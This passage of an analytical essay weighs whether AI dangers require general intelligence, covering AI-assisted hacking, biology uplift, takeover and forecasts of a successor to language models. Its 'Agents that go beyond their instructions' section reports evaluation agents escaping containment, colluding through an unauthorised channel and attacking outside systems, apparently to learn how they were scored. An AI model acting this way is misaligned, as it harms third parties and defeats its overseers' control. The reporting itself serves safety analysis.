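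The missing security team matters most, because avoiding detection seems, from Irregular's figures, to be the skill that improved least. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

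The objection about safeguards is weaker than it looks, because they protect only against people who have to use the public product. They probably do stop most amateurs there. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The product has other filters too. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer's filters don't apply. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, and he expects some as capable as Astra during 2027. If the estimate is right, the safeguards protect for half a year at most.

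Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen this increase since September. The attackers mostly connect cheap models to software that security companies wrote to test their clients' defences. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have helped somebody attack the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the investigation was unfinished, and reports that payments continued and the department had found no evidence of lost data.

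None of this was a catastrophe. The NCSC says that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and gained no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. They became faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it also expects AI to leave hostile actors' goals mostly unchanged. That is somewhat reassuring about criminals, since most want money and a ruined country can't pay them. It is less reassuring about states at war, or about groups that already want mass destruction and have lacked only the skill.

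### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner and supports the sceptic better. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those who had help from language models succeeded on the main measure of laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those in the comparison group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with the models and five without. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a large effect, so it doesn't show that the models helped, but they may have helped somewhat. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results may not apply to newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed on the same cyber range where the newer Astra succeeded.

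Anthropic looked at a different group, attackers who already had ample resources. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help them. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was assessing its own model, and a company has a commercial reason to find a threshold uncrossed, though Anthropic also published the unwelcome finding about well-resourced attackers.

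Language models have probably improved more slowly at biology than at hacking because a computer can't check the work. Sceptics expect models to struggle with tasks that a computer can't check. A program can tell in seconds whether a computer break-in succeeded, but an experiment with living cells takes days or weeks and needs someone with hands-on lab training.

A model wouldn't need general intelligence to become dangerous in biology. It would be dangerous if it could design a pathogen well and guide a person through the practical steps, even if it remained hopeless at running a business or learning to drive. Whether a model gains these abilities depends on biological data, better simulations and perhaps robot laboratories. A long search for a successor to language models wouldn't delay any of these.

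### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which they had to develop attacks on software, when some of them, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation marked their work.

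In METR's account, the agents had a score to raise and both the skill and the opportunity to escape their environment, with no sign of hostility to anyone. Developers reward models for high scores throughout reinforcement learning, so this combination could arise wherever an agent is skilled enough and its environment is insecure enough.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By October it could resume most of its work. It called the incident one of several across the sector.

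A defender of the argument can say that these were containment failures in hacking tests, where agents had already been told to attack something, and that engineers can fix such failures. This defense has some merit. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and it believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July attack. It then reused the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

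AISI's results point the other way. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. AISI counted completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from Astra being better at completing them. That is still worrying, because if a model's skill grows faster than its restraint, the harm grows even when its inclination to overstep stays the same or falls somewhat.

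These incidents have been small compared with the catastrophes people fear from AI, but they show that language models can act against their operators' wishes in the real world without being generally intelligent.

### Takeover

The unstated premise that danger requires general intelligence is most plausible for takeover, because a system can be superhuman at finding software flaws and still have no chance of taking over. Results that look alarming for cybersecurity are less worrying as evidence about takeover. On Zero Energy, people chose the goal, the run lasted hours, nobody tried to stop the AI, and success meant recovering a scrambled copy of one administrator's password. To take over, an AI would have to keep its access to computers and electricity while governments tried to cut it off, and recover from failures that no test had prepared it for.

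In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes finds it hard to believe that a dangerous AI would need a robot body, though Rao's argument implies that it would. He thinks it would probably need some way of acting, even if it could only open documents. Current agents can already do that, but Byrnes thinks they lack the kind of learning that would let them achieve much by acting. He expects a successor to have it.

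Even so, general intelligence is a rough proxy for the ability to take over. A person has general intelligence, but no single person could overpower the rest of humanity. An AI would need some further advantage, such as speed or a vast number of copies. It would not need every human ability. It could be poor at history essays, slow to learn new crafts and unable to run a shop, as long as it was good enough at planning, hacking and persuading people. The 700 agents that joined in July's attack had a rough form of one such advantage, since they could share what they found and attack together. Nobody knows how far that would get them against determined opponents over a year, and no experiment has come close to testing it.

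Ord avoids the term AGI for a related reason. In his essay for Forethought, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from below but hard to locate once hikers are in the mist. He notes that a piece in *Nature* has already argued that today's leading models count as AGI, though he would set the bar higher. He prefers a threshold based on AI's effects. His own forecast uses the power to take over and a doubled pace of science, and he also mentions AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He groups these as changes that would upset most people's plans, but they need not happen at the same time. A collection of specialised systems might double the pace of research without being able to take over.

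There is no direct evidence on either side, so any estimate of when an AI takeover could happen has to rest on what a takeover would require. The sceptics' list of abilities that language models lack is relevant here, and if the sceptics are right, a takeover probably does have to wait for a successor to language models.

### Which dangers could wait

The limits of language models could delay an AI takeover if a successor takes as long to develop as supporters of the argument think. But people are already misusing AI for cyberattacks, and agents that exceeded their instructions caused harm several times in 2026. The danger from AI-assisted biological weapons has been delayed so far, but the length of the delay depends on progress in one field, not on the search for a successor.

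Another decade without general intelligence wouldn't stop the other dangers from growing. Even if the sceptics are right, language models could keep improving at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into computers. If companies responded to disappointing progress elsewhere by concentrating on the skills that were still improving, hacking ability might even grow faster.

Someone can still defend step 3 by saying that "dangerous AI" means only AI that could take over, and many people who worry about AI do mean that. Human extinction is so much worse than a wave of cyberattacks that it makes sense to treat it separately. But then the most that could follow in step 4 is that there is no need yet to prepare for a takeover. Hospitals, banks and governments would still have to prepare for models as capable as Astra that anyone can download, which Haigh estimates will be available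 during 2027.

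## How long the next breakthrough may take

If an AI takeover requires a successor to language models, its timing depends first on how long people take to find the key idea. Discoveries are hard to predict, especially ones nobody can yet describe, so forecasters work indirectly. Some look at how long earlier breakthroughs took, and others guess how many ideas are still missing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses from his own sense of the field that the next paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and adds that nobody really knows.

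### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will, at the median, last as many more years as it has already lasted. The law follows if someone who knows nothing else treats today as a random moment in the period between one breakthrough and the next. If that period is *T* years long and *a* years of it have passed, the fraction *a/T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

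The wait will last more than another *t* years only if *T* is greater than *a + t*, which means that the fraction gone is less than *a/(a + t)*. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of that is *a/(a + t)*. The chance that the breakthrough comes within *t* years is the remainder:

*chance within t years = t/(a + t)*

The median wait is *a*. There is a 25% chance that the wait will be less than a third of *a*, and a 10% chance that it will be more than nine times *a*.

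Alexander wrote in 2026, nine years after the transformer, so the median wait for another breakthrough of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for a breakthrough as large as that, and a 25% chance of one within about five. He remarks in Astral Codex Ten that three to five years is about as long as people who believe in language models expect AGI to take anyway.

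That comparison is a little unfair, because he compares a one-in-four chance with other people's central expectations. The medians are 2035 and 2042, which are later than the believers' dates but less than two decades away.

### How deep the missing idea lies

The law's answer depends heavily on which past breakthrough the missing one resembles. Applying it to each dated landmark on Alexander's list gives very different results:

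| Landmark of comparable size | Years since (in 2026) | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance of waiting over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 9% |
| Training from human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 17% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 44% |
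| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years | 75% |

So the search alone will probably take two decades only if nothing as important as the missing idea has appeared since about 2006. On this list, the missing idea would then have to be more fundamental than deep learning. For someone who agrees with LeCun that AGI will be a deep network of a new kind, the median wait is nine years, or 16 at most. Someone who thinks deep learning itself was a wrong turn can reasonably expect to wait until the second half of the century.

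The law also has problems that remain whichever landmark is chosen. Each row uses a single gap, and people recognise landmarks only in hindsight. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the law's median forecast would have been 1985. Deep learning took until 2010, and under the law a delay at least that long had about a one in five chance. That isn't a bad miss, but one case is little evidence of the law's reliability. The forecast also moves later as time passes. If nothing comparable to the transformer appears by 2035, the median becomes 2053.

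More seriously, the law gives an estimate of when the next breakthrough of a given size will come, but that breakthrough may not provide what language models lack. Alexander lists two landmarks since 2017, and the sceptics say neither solved the main problem.

### Davidson's starting point

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI without a list of landmarks. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since received only yearly reports on how much effort went into the field and whether it had produced AGI. He then asks what chance that person should give to AGI by 2036.

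He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Lindy's law, applied to a period that has lasted 65 years, gives the same answer because its reasoning is nearly the same.

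Davidson rejects the 20% because Laplace's rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI by 1957, which is far too high. He replaces the 50% with a lower first-year probability based on similar cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favours values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%. In terms of Lindy's law, using 1 in 300 is equivalent to adding about three centuries to the age of the search.

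A trial doesn't have to be a calendar year. Davidson also counts each fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow fast, which packs more trials into the years to 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
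| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then combines the three definitions and gives some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate of the chance of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

This is one of the better supports for step 3, since it makes AGI unlikely even this century. But Davidson designed it as a starting point that people should revise in the light of other evidence, and he left out anything about how close the field had come. He published it in March 2021, before ChatGPT. The results of 2026 make it harder to argue, as a sceptic might, that language models have brought the missing idea no nearer and so there is nothing to revise.

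The estimate also gives less support to near-certainty that AGI won't come soon. Davidson finds that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arrival by 2036. Anyone who puts the probability of that below about 5% must have thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer that Epoch AI published, called the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson explains in his report that the method needs only a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might require, not real trials. That answers the objection, but the numbers still depend on judgement, as he admits.

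### When more than one idea is missing

Applying Lindy's law once treats the successor as a single discovery. If it needs two, and nobody can start looking for one until somebody has found the other, the wait grows sharply. Suppose that each idea has a median wait of nine years and an equal chance of turning up in any year. The time until several such ideas have arrived in sequence follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution:

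| Ideas needed in sequence | Chance within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 54% | 79% | 9 years |
| Two | 2% | 18% | 46% | 22 years |
| Three | 0.2% | 4% | 20% | 35 years |

Needing a second idea more than doubles the median wait, but it cuts the chance of an early arrival by a much larger factor, because both searches have to finish quickly. This also happens under Lindy's law. If two transformer-sized ideas must come one after the other, Alexander's 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years drops to about 4%.

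If two ideas are needed, the wait is shorter when different groups can look for them at the same time. The median is then about 16 years instead of 22, and the chance of finding both within ten years is 29% instead of 18%. Adding researchers would also shorten the wait more in this case, since they could divide the work.

Nobody knows how many ideas are missing. If the number is equally likely to be one, two or three, the chance of finding them all within three years is about 8%. Nearly nine-tenths of that chance comes from the case where only one is missing. A forecaster who gives a high chance of an early successor is therefore in effect claiming that the field is probably one idea short.

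Davidson also modeled AGI as a series of goals to reach in order. This lowered the chance of success in the first decades of research but made little difference to his estimate for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many goals the field had reached by 2020. Some of the required ideas may well be in use today.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argues against confident short timelines, thinks that a strong mind needs many ideas about algorithms, that evolution found them through an enormous search with very rich feedback, and that people have found few of them. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested, purely as an illustration, that the brain might combine 20 separate innovations, each difficult to work out. Each would have been useful by itself, since evolution proceeds by small improvements, and the human genome has room for that many.

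Byrnes doubts that many ideas are missing. He thinks that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does most of the important work, and that AI researchers already know about the other useful parts, such as several kinds of learning from error and reward. Another commenter, replying to Benson-Tilsen, argued that the problem can contain only a limited number of hard, independent obstacles, since evolution got past all of them by crude trial and error. This is a fair reason to doubt that hundreds of ideas are missing, but we can't tell from it whether one or five are, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

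The number of ideas needed also depends on how large an idea is. Abram Demski, who debated Benson-Tilsen, notes that AI companies have changed their training methods twice when the old ones reached their limits, adding human feedback in 2022 and reinforcement learning on checkable problems in 2024. If the missing ideas are of that size and one arrives every two years, even five in a row would take only about ten years. Another participant in the debate compared this to whack-a-mole, with new problems appearing as fast as people solve the old ones. Demski replied that researchers improving AI can fail as often as they like and try again.

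That reasoning works if the missing abilities are separate faults. Benson-Tilsen thinks they come from one deep deficiency, the inability to form concepts from scratch rather than absorb them from human writing. If he is right, the two earlier changes of recipe are poor evidence of how long the next one will take.

### Whether more researchers make up for harder ideas

People usually find the easy ideas first, which is a reason to expect the next breakthrough to take longer than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), measures this effect in several industries. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out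 of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in the chip industry's research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep progress steady.

The same study also supports the opposite view, because the industry increased its effort that much and chips kept improving. Bloom and colleagues conclude that growing research effort has sustained exponential growth by making up for falling productivity. Alexander makes roughly this argument about AI. He says that fields attract more researchers as ideas get harder to find, and that the two effects tend to cancel, which keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented in science, and concludes that Lindy's law gives an upper limit on the wait. He offers no figures for this.

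His reasoning is easier to check if we apply Lindy's law to the amount of research done instead of to years. The median wait is then the time it takes for the total research ever done to double. If that total doubles every five years, the median wait is five years, no matter how long ago the last breakthrough was. A reader of Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, reached a similar result by counting the people who take an interest in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling time before AI arrives.

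In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), Benson-Tilsen replies that most of the growth in research is in the wrong kind of work. He argues that the scarce input is original thought about the nature of intelligence. Many of the new researchers think alike, and many spend their time scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas. Where one insight depends on another, extra people barely speed things up. If he is right, the total amount of original thought may be doubling slowly even while conference attendance grows quickly.

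The chip industry is an imperfect test of this disagreement. Its engineers knew what they were trying to improve, could measure it every year, and had many problems to divide among them. That is more like scaling language models than looking for their replacement. The study is therefore good evidence that money and people can keep a known kind of progress going, but it provides little evidence of how long a new kind takes to appear. Extra researchers should still help somewhat, since even a small share of a much larger field may exceed the number of people who worked on new ideas in 2010. Whether that share grows depends partly on funding, and AI tools might also make each researcher more productive.

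### Whether somebody would have found it already

One objection is that if a much better AI method existed, someone would have found it by now, because companies have spent billions of dollars on AI and anyone who found such a method would become extremely rich. Byrnes associates this reasoning with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Byrnes accepts part of it, agreeing that very profitable technologies seldom improve suddenly through advances that people could have made many years earlier.

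But he thinks it happens occasionally. His examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which is thickest where players most often hit the ball. Another is the study of cause and effect in statistics, where experts remained confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple, elegant framework. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved, even though a proof would earn a million dollars and lasting fame. The proof may still be short and simple, since mathematicians have often worked hard to find proofs that looked simple afterwards.

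Luggage makers weren't spending billions on research, so the suitcase is weak evidence about AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, so Lindy's law would give a median wait of another 167 years for a proof. The example supports Byrnes's claim that a better paradigm may exist even though a determined search hasn't found it. But it also weakens any claim that people will find it soon, because a search that has failed for that long can keep failing.

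Byrnes argues that a learning method exists that can do what he thinks language models can't. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into the genome, which limits how complicated the cortex's learning method can be. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

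The cortex proves that general intelligence is possible, but not that its method is unknown to AI researchers. One of Byrnes's critics quotes Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, as writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic adds that several rival network designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, and takes this as a sign that most of the remaining gains come from scale. But someone who believes that language models have reached their limit can't use this argument, because it implies that present methods are close to sufficient.

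A more modest version of the objection still holds. Capable people have looked for something better and failed, so it's probably hard to find. How strong this evidence is depends on whether they had a fair chance. Another commenter on Byrnes's post estimated very roughly that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That many operations cost about $200,000 to run on rented chips in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Until recently, then, few researchers could afford to test a learning method at the scale of a brain, let alone run many such tests. The commenter thought this alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

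Vladimir Nesov made a related point under TsviBT's post. Blind tinkering becomes less promising after researchers have tried many experiments with the same parts and found nothing new. But recent AI has produced many new parts, and people haven't yet tried all the ways of combining them. So failures from before 2020 are a poor guide to the next ten years, and the failures since then cover only a short time.

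### What neuroscience's failure predicts

Neuroscientists still can't explain how the cortex works. By Byrnes's account, there are dozens of contradictory theories about what its six or so layers do, and the simulations based on them are toys. He expects the successor to language models to work like a brain, which leaves him especially open to an objection from one commenter. The commenter argued that neuroscience is "a pretty old field" that hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, and that some impressive behaviour from language models doesn't mean the answer is one insight away. The commenter found this a great relief. Under Lindy's law, which estimates the remaining time from the time already elapsed, a hundred years of failure gives a median of another hundred.

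There are reasons not to take that number literally. A successor needs only the part of the brain's design that lets it learn and think. Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that AGI will come soon, expects that part to be considerably simpler than the whole brain. Neuroscientists have also spent much of the century on other questions, and had no affordable way to test whether a theory of the cortex could produce intelligence.

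AI doesn't have to wait for neuroscience either. Researchers developed the transformer without any accepted theory of the cortex. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks, and the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence" instead of re-creating human biology. If there are many routes, it matters less that we don't understand the brain's. But this argument doesn't help Byrnes much, since his confidence that a better method exists comes largely from the brain.

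He argues in his defence that fields can change quickly after long neglect. Deep learning was a minor field as recently as 2012, and language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He admits that the brain could take more than 25 years to understand, and he doubts that anyone will succeed in under five, given where researchers are now. The commenter who discussed the cost of computation put the chance of AGI over the next decade at about 20% if progress with language models stalls, depending on how it stalls. That is much lower than the 53% chance that Lindy's law gives for another breakthrough as large as the transformer. The commenter who felt relieved would presumably give a much lower figure than 20%.

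Neuroscience's failure is a good reason to expect the brain-like route to be slow, but a weaker reason to expect every route to be slow. A sceptic who thinks the missing piece is an addition to language models, such as Chollet's search through programs, shouldn't give that failure much weight.

### Why confident dates are unwarranted

Benson-Tilsen expects a long wait. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075. He described these figures as little better than guesses and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. He thought the remaining ideas might take only a couple of decades, or the problem might be extremely hard. He would have set the 3% to 10% estimate lower, but he allowed for the possibility that his whole picture was wrong.

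He is also a persistent critic of people who claim to know that AGI is close. Some argue that the old obstacles are gone, so success could come at any time. He answers that a bridge doesn't stay up merely because nothing prevents it from staying up. Somebody has to know how to build it. Others say that the field needs just one more thing, such as memory or continual learning. But a new method with that name may have little of the power people imagined when they asked for it. For example, AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. That is much simpler than the self-play through which children learn, and it doesn't mean that the richer kind is close.

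Nick Tarleton, another commenter, asked why Benson-Tilsen was so confident that the problem was hard. He couldn't see what ruled out a clever way of letting models keep learning that needed little new theory and made up for its inefficiency with brute force. Benson-Tilsen replied that minds are about the most richly structured things there are, and that it would be odd to produce one by default. Both were relying on intuition, and neither had a way to measure how far there was left to go.

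Benson-Tilsen wrote that anyone whose median date for AGI is around 2029 is either overconfident or knows something decisive that he doesn't. He said the same of anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2029 below 0.05%. Bouchard's estimate of well under 0.1% by 2032 is close to that threshold and perhaps below it.

Demski, who gave roughly even odds of runaway AI self-improvement by 2029, acknowledged that such estimates are unstable. His median was decades away when he had been talking to Benson-Tilsen, and a few years away after conversations with Kokotajlo.

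## Whether money reaches the search, and whether it would last

Estimates of search time depend on people continuing to look for the missing idea. Alexander also expects the number of researchers to keep growing, which would make up for ideas getting harder to find. But researchers need salaries and computers, and most of the money in AI pays for language models. If little of it reaches people looking for a successor, the search could take longer than the size of the industry suggests. Funding could also fall just when the search most needs it, because a clear failure of language models would persuade researchers to look elsewhere while frightening the people who pay them.

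### Companies betting against language models

Journalists call a start-up that does AI research before it has much to sell a "neolab". The Economist found that founders had set up 29 of them in two years and raised $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Only some of that money is for finding a successor to language models. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion, offers a service for customising AI models. UA.News reports in *Jeff Dean's AI startup raises $1.2 billion* that Discovery Loop, the new company of Google's former chief scientist, uses AI agents to improve its own models and infrastructure. Both companies could do well even if language models need no successor.

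AMI Labs, in Paris, is the clearest bet against language models. Yann LeCun founded it after leaving Meta in November 2025. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that he had fallen out with Mark Zuckerberg over the future of AI and had publicly called language models a "dead end". AMI is working on world models, which predict the results of actions so that a system can plan. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warning that a company which "starts with fundamental research" can't release a product in three months or have revenue in six. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reports that AMI began with about a dozen employees.

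Ineffable Intelligence, in London, is testing something close to Sutton's diagnosis by training agents through trial and error in simulations. Its founder, David Silver, helped build AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, and later worked on Google's Gemini. He and Sutton wrote a paper predicting that AI will come to learn mostly from its own experience. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that he thinks language models are limited because they learn from what people already know.

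Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is richer and harder to classify. Sutskever thinks AI has moved from an age of scaling, when more data and chips were enough, to an age of research, when progress needs new ideas, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов* reports that he says the company concentrates on neglected aspects of how the human brain works, which sounds a little like Byrnes's programme. But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that the secret product may be a language model. The company has shown the public nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether it is looking for a successor to language models or a better version of them.

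Safe Superintelligence's finances are unclear too. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in July, and that neither company disclosed the amount. The Economist puts it at $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

Three other companies train models on images, video or games instead of mainly on text. World Labs, whose founder Fei-Fei Li created the image collection that helped to start the deep learning boom, builds models of three-dimensional spaces. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, according to Channel NewsAsia's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs*. The shares go to World Labs' owners, so the price overstates what the company has had to spend on research. It had raised $1.23 billion by February,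 according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*.

General Intuition trains on clips that video game players upload, which come with a record of what the player did. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) describes the company's second large funding round in four months. Odyssey ML, which develops models that simulate the physical world, has raised money from Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, according to *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (The Irish Times, 2026).

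Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to train and run AI with much less data and computation. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that investors gave the company $1 billion a few months after a first round of $180 million, although it sells nothing.

| Company | Money raised | Latest round | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion or $8 billion | July 2026 | Globes; Singh |
| World Labs | $1.23 billion | February 2026 | The Indian Express |
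| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | Late 2026 | Ámbito |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 2026 | City AM |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | Financial Express |
| General Intuition | More than $650 million | September 2026 | Takahashi |
| Odyssey ML | €267 million (one round) | June 2026 | The Irish Times |

### What the sums amount to

Together the seven have raised about $13 billion, more than half of it by Safe Superintelligence. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 alone (Tom's Hardware, 2026). AMI's whole round is about 0.14% of that figure, and the seven companies' combined funding is less than 2%. So, leaving aside research inside the large companies, very little of today's investment pays for the search for a successor to language models.

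Even that figure may be too high, because the label "world model" covers many kinds of work. LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would be calling itself a world model company to raise funding. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes Li calling the term one of the most "overloaded" in AI. World Labs' first product makes 3D scenes, and a small company called Overworld builds game worlds that adapt as a character moves through them. This work could succeed completely without giving AI the abilities that the sceptics think it lacks. If we count only AMI and Ineffable, whose founders set out to replace language models as the route to general intelligence, the total falls to $2.1 billion, or 0.3% of the four firms' spending.

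However, the search is better funded than a comparison with the cost of data centres suggests. Much of the $725 billion pays for machines that will answer customers' questions, whereas testing an idea can be cheap. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight chips. Even if a successor needs experiments on the scale of a human brain, a billion dollars would pay for many of them. The commenter on Byrnes's post who estimated a brain's lifetime of computation put its cost at about $200,000 in 2025. AMI's money would buy about 5,000 such lifetimes if the company spent it on nothing else.

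Funding for the search is therefore small compared with the industry's spending, but much larger than any that AI researchers with unusual ideas had before. A lack of money alone is unlikely to stop LeCun or Silver in the next few years. They could run out of good ideas, or find that their ideas work only at a scale they can't afford.

### Inside the large companies

The large companies probably spend more on unproven ideas than the start-ups do, but none of them publishes a breakdown. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that went to testing something other than a variation on a language model. If a twentieth did, that would be $250 million, about what AMI would spend in a year if its money lasted four years.

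Published work shows that large companies do explore alternatives, and that they take an interest in the two gaps sceptics name most often, a model of the world and lasting memory. Google DeepMind has built Genie 3, which generates an environment that a user can move through, and Google researchers have described Titans, a network design whose memory keeps learning while the model is in use. Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model of the kind LeCun favours, while he still worked there. Nvidia has its own family of world models, called Cosmos (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). These projects don't show how much effort companies put into alternatives, and companies have reason to keep the most promising work secret.

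However, several researchers have left large laboratories, and some might have stayed if the companies had been eager to pay for their ideas. Those who left include LeCun, Silver, Sutskever and Jerry Tworek, who had a key part in building OpenAI's reasoning models and left to start Core Automation. The Decoder reports that Tworek sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces. But researchers also leave for money and independence, and those who are content with their budgets don't make the news. The companies also still have ties to the research, since Google has invested in both Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence.

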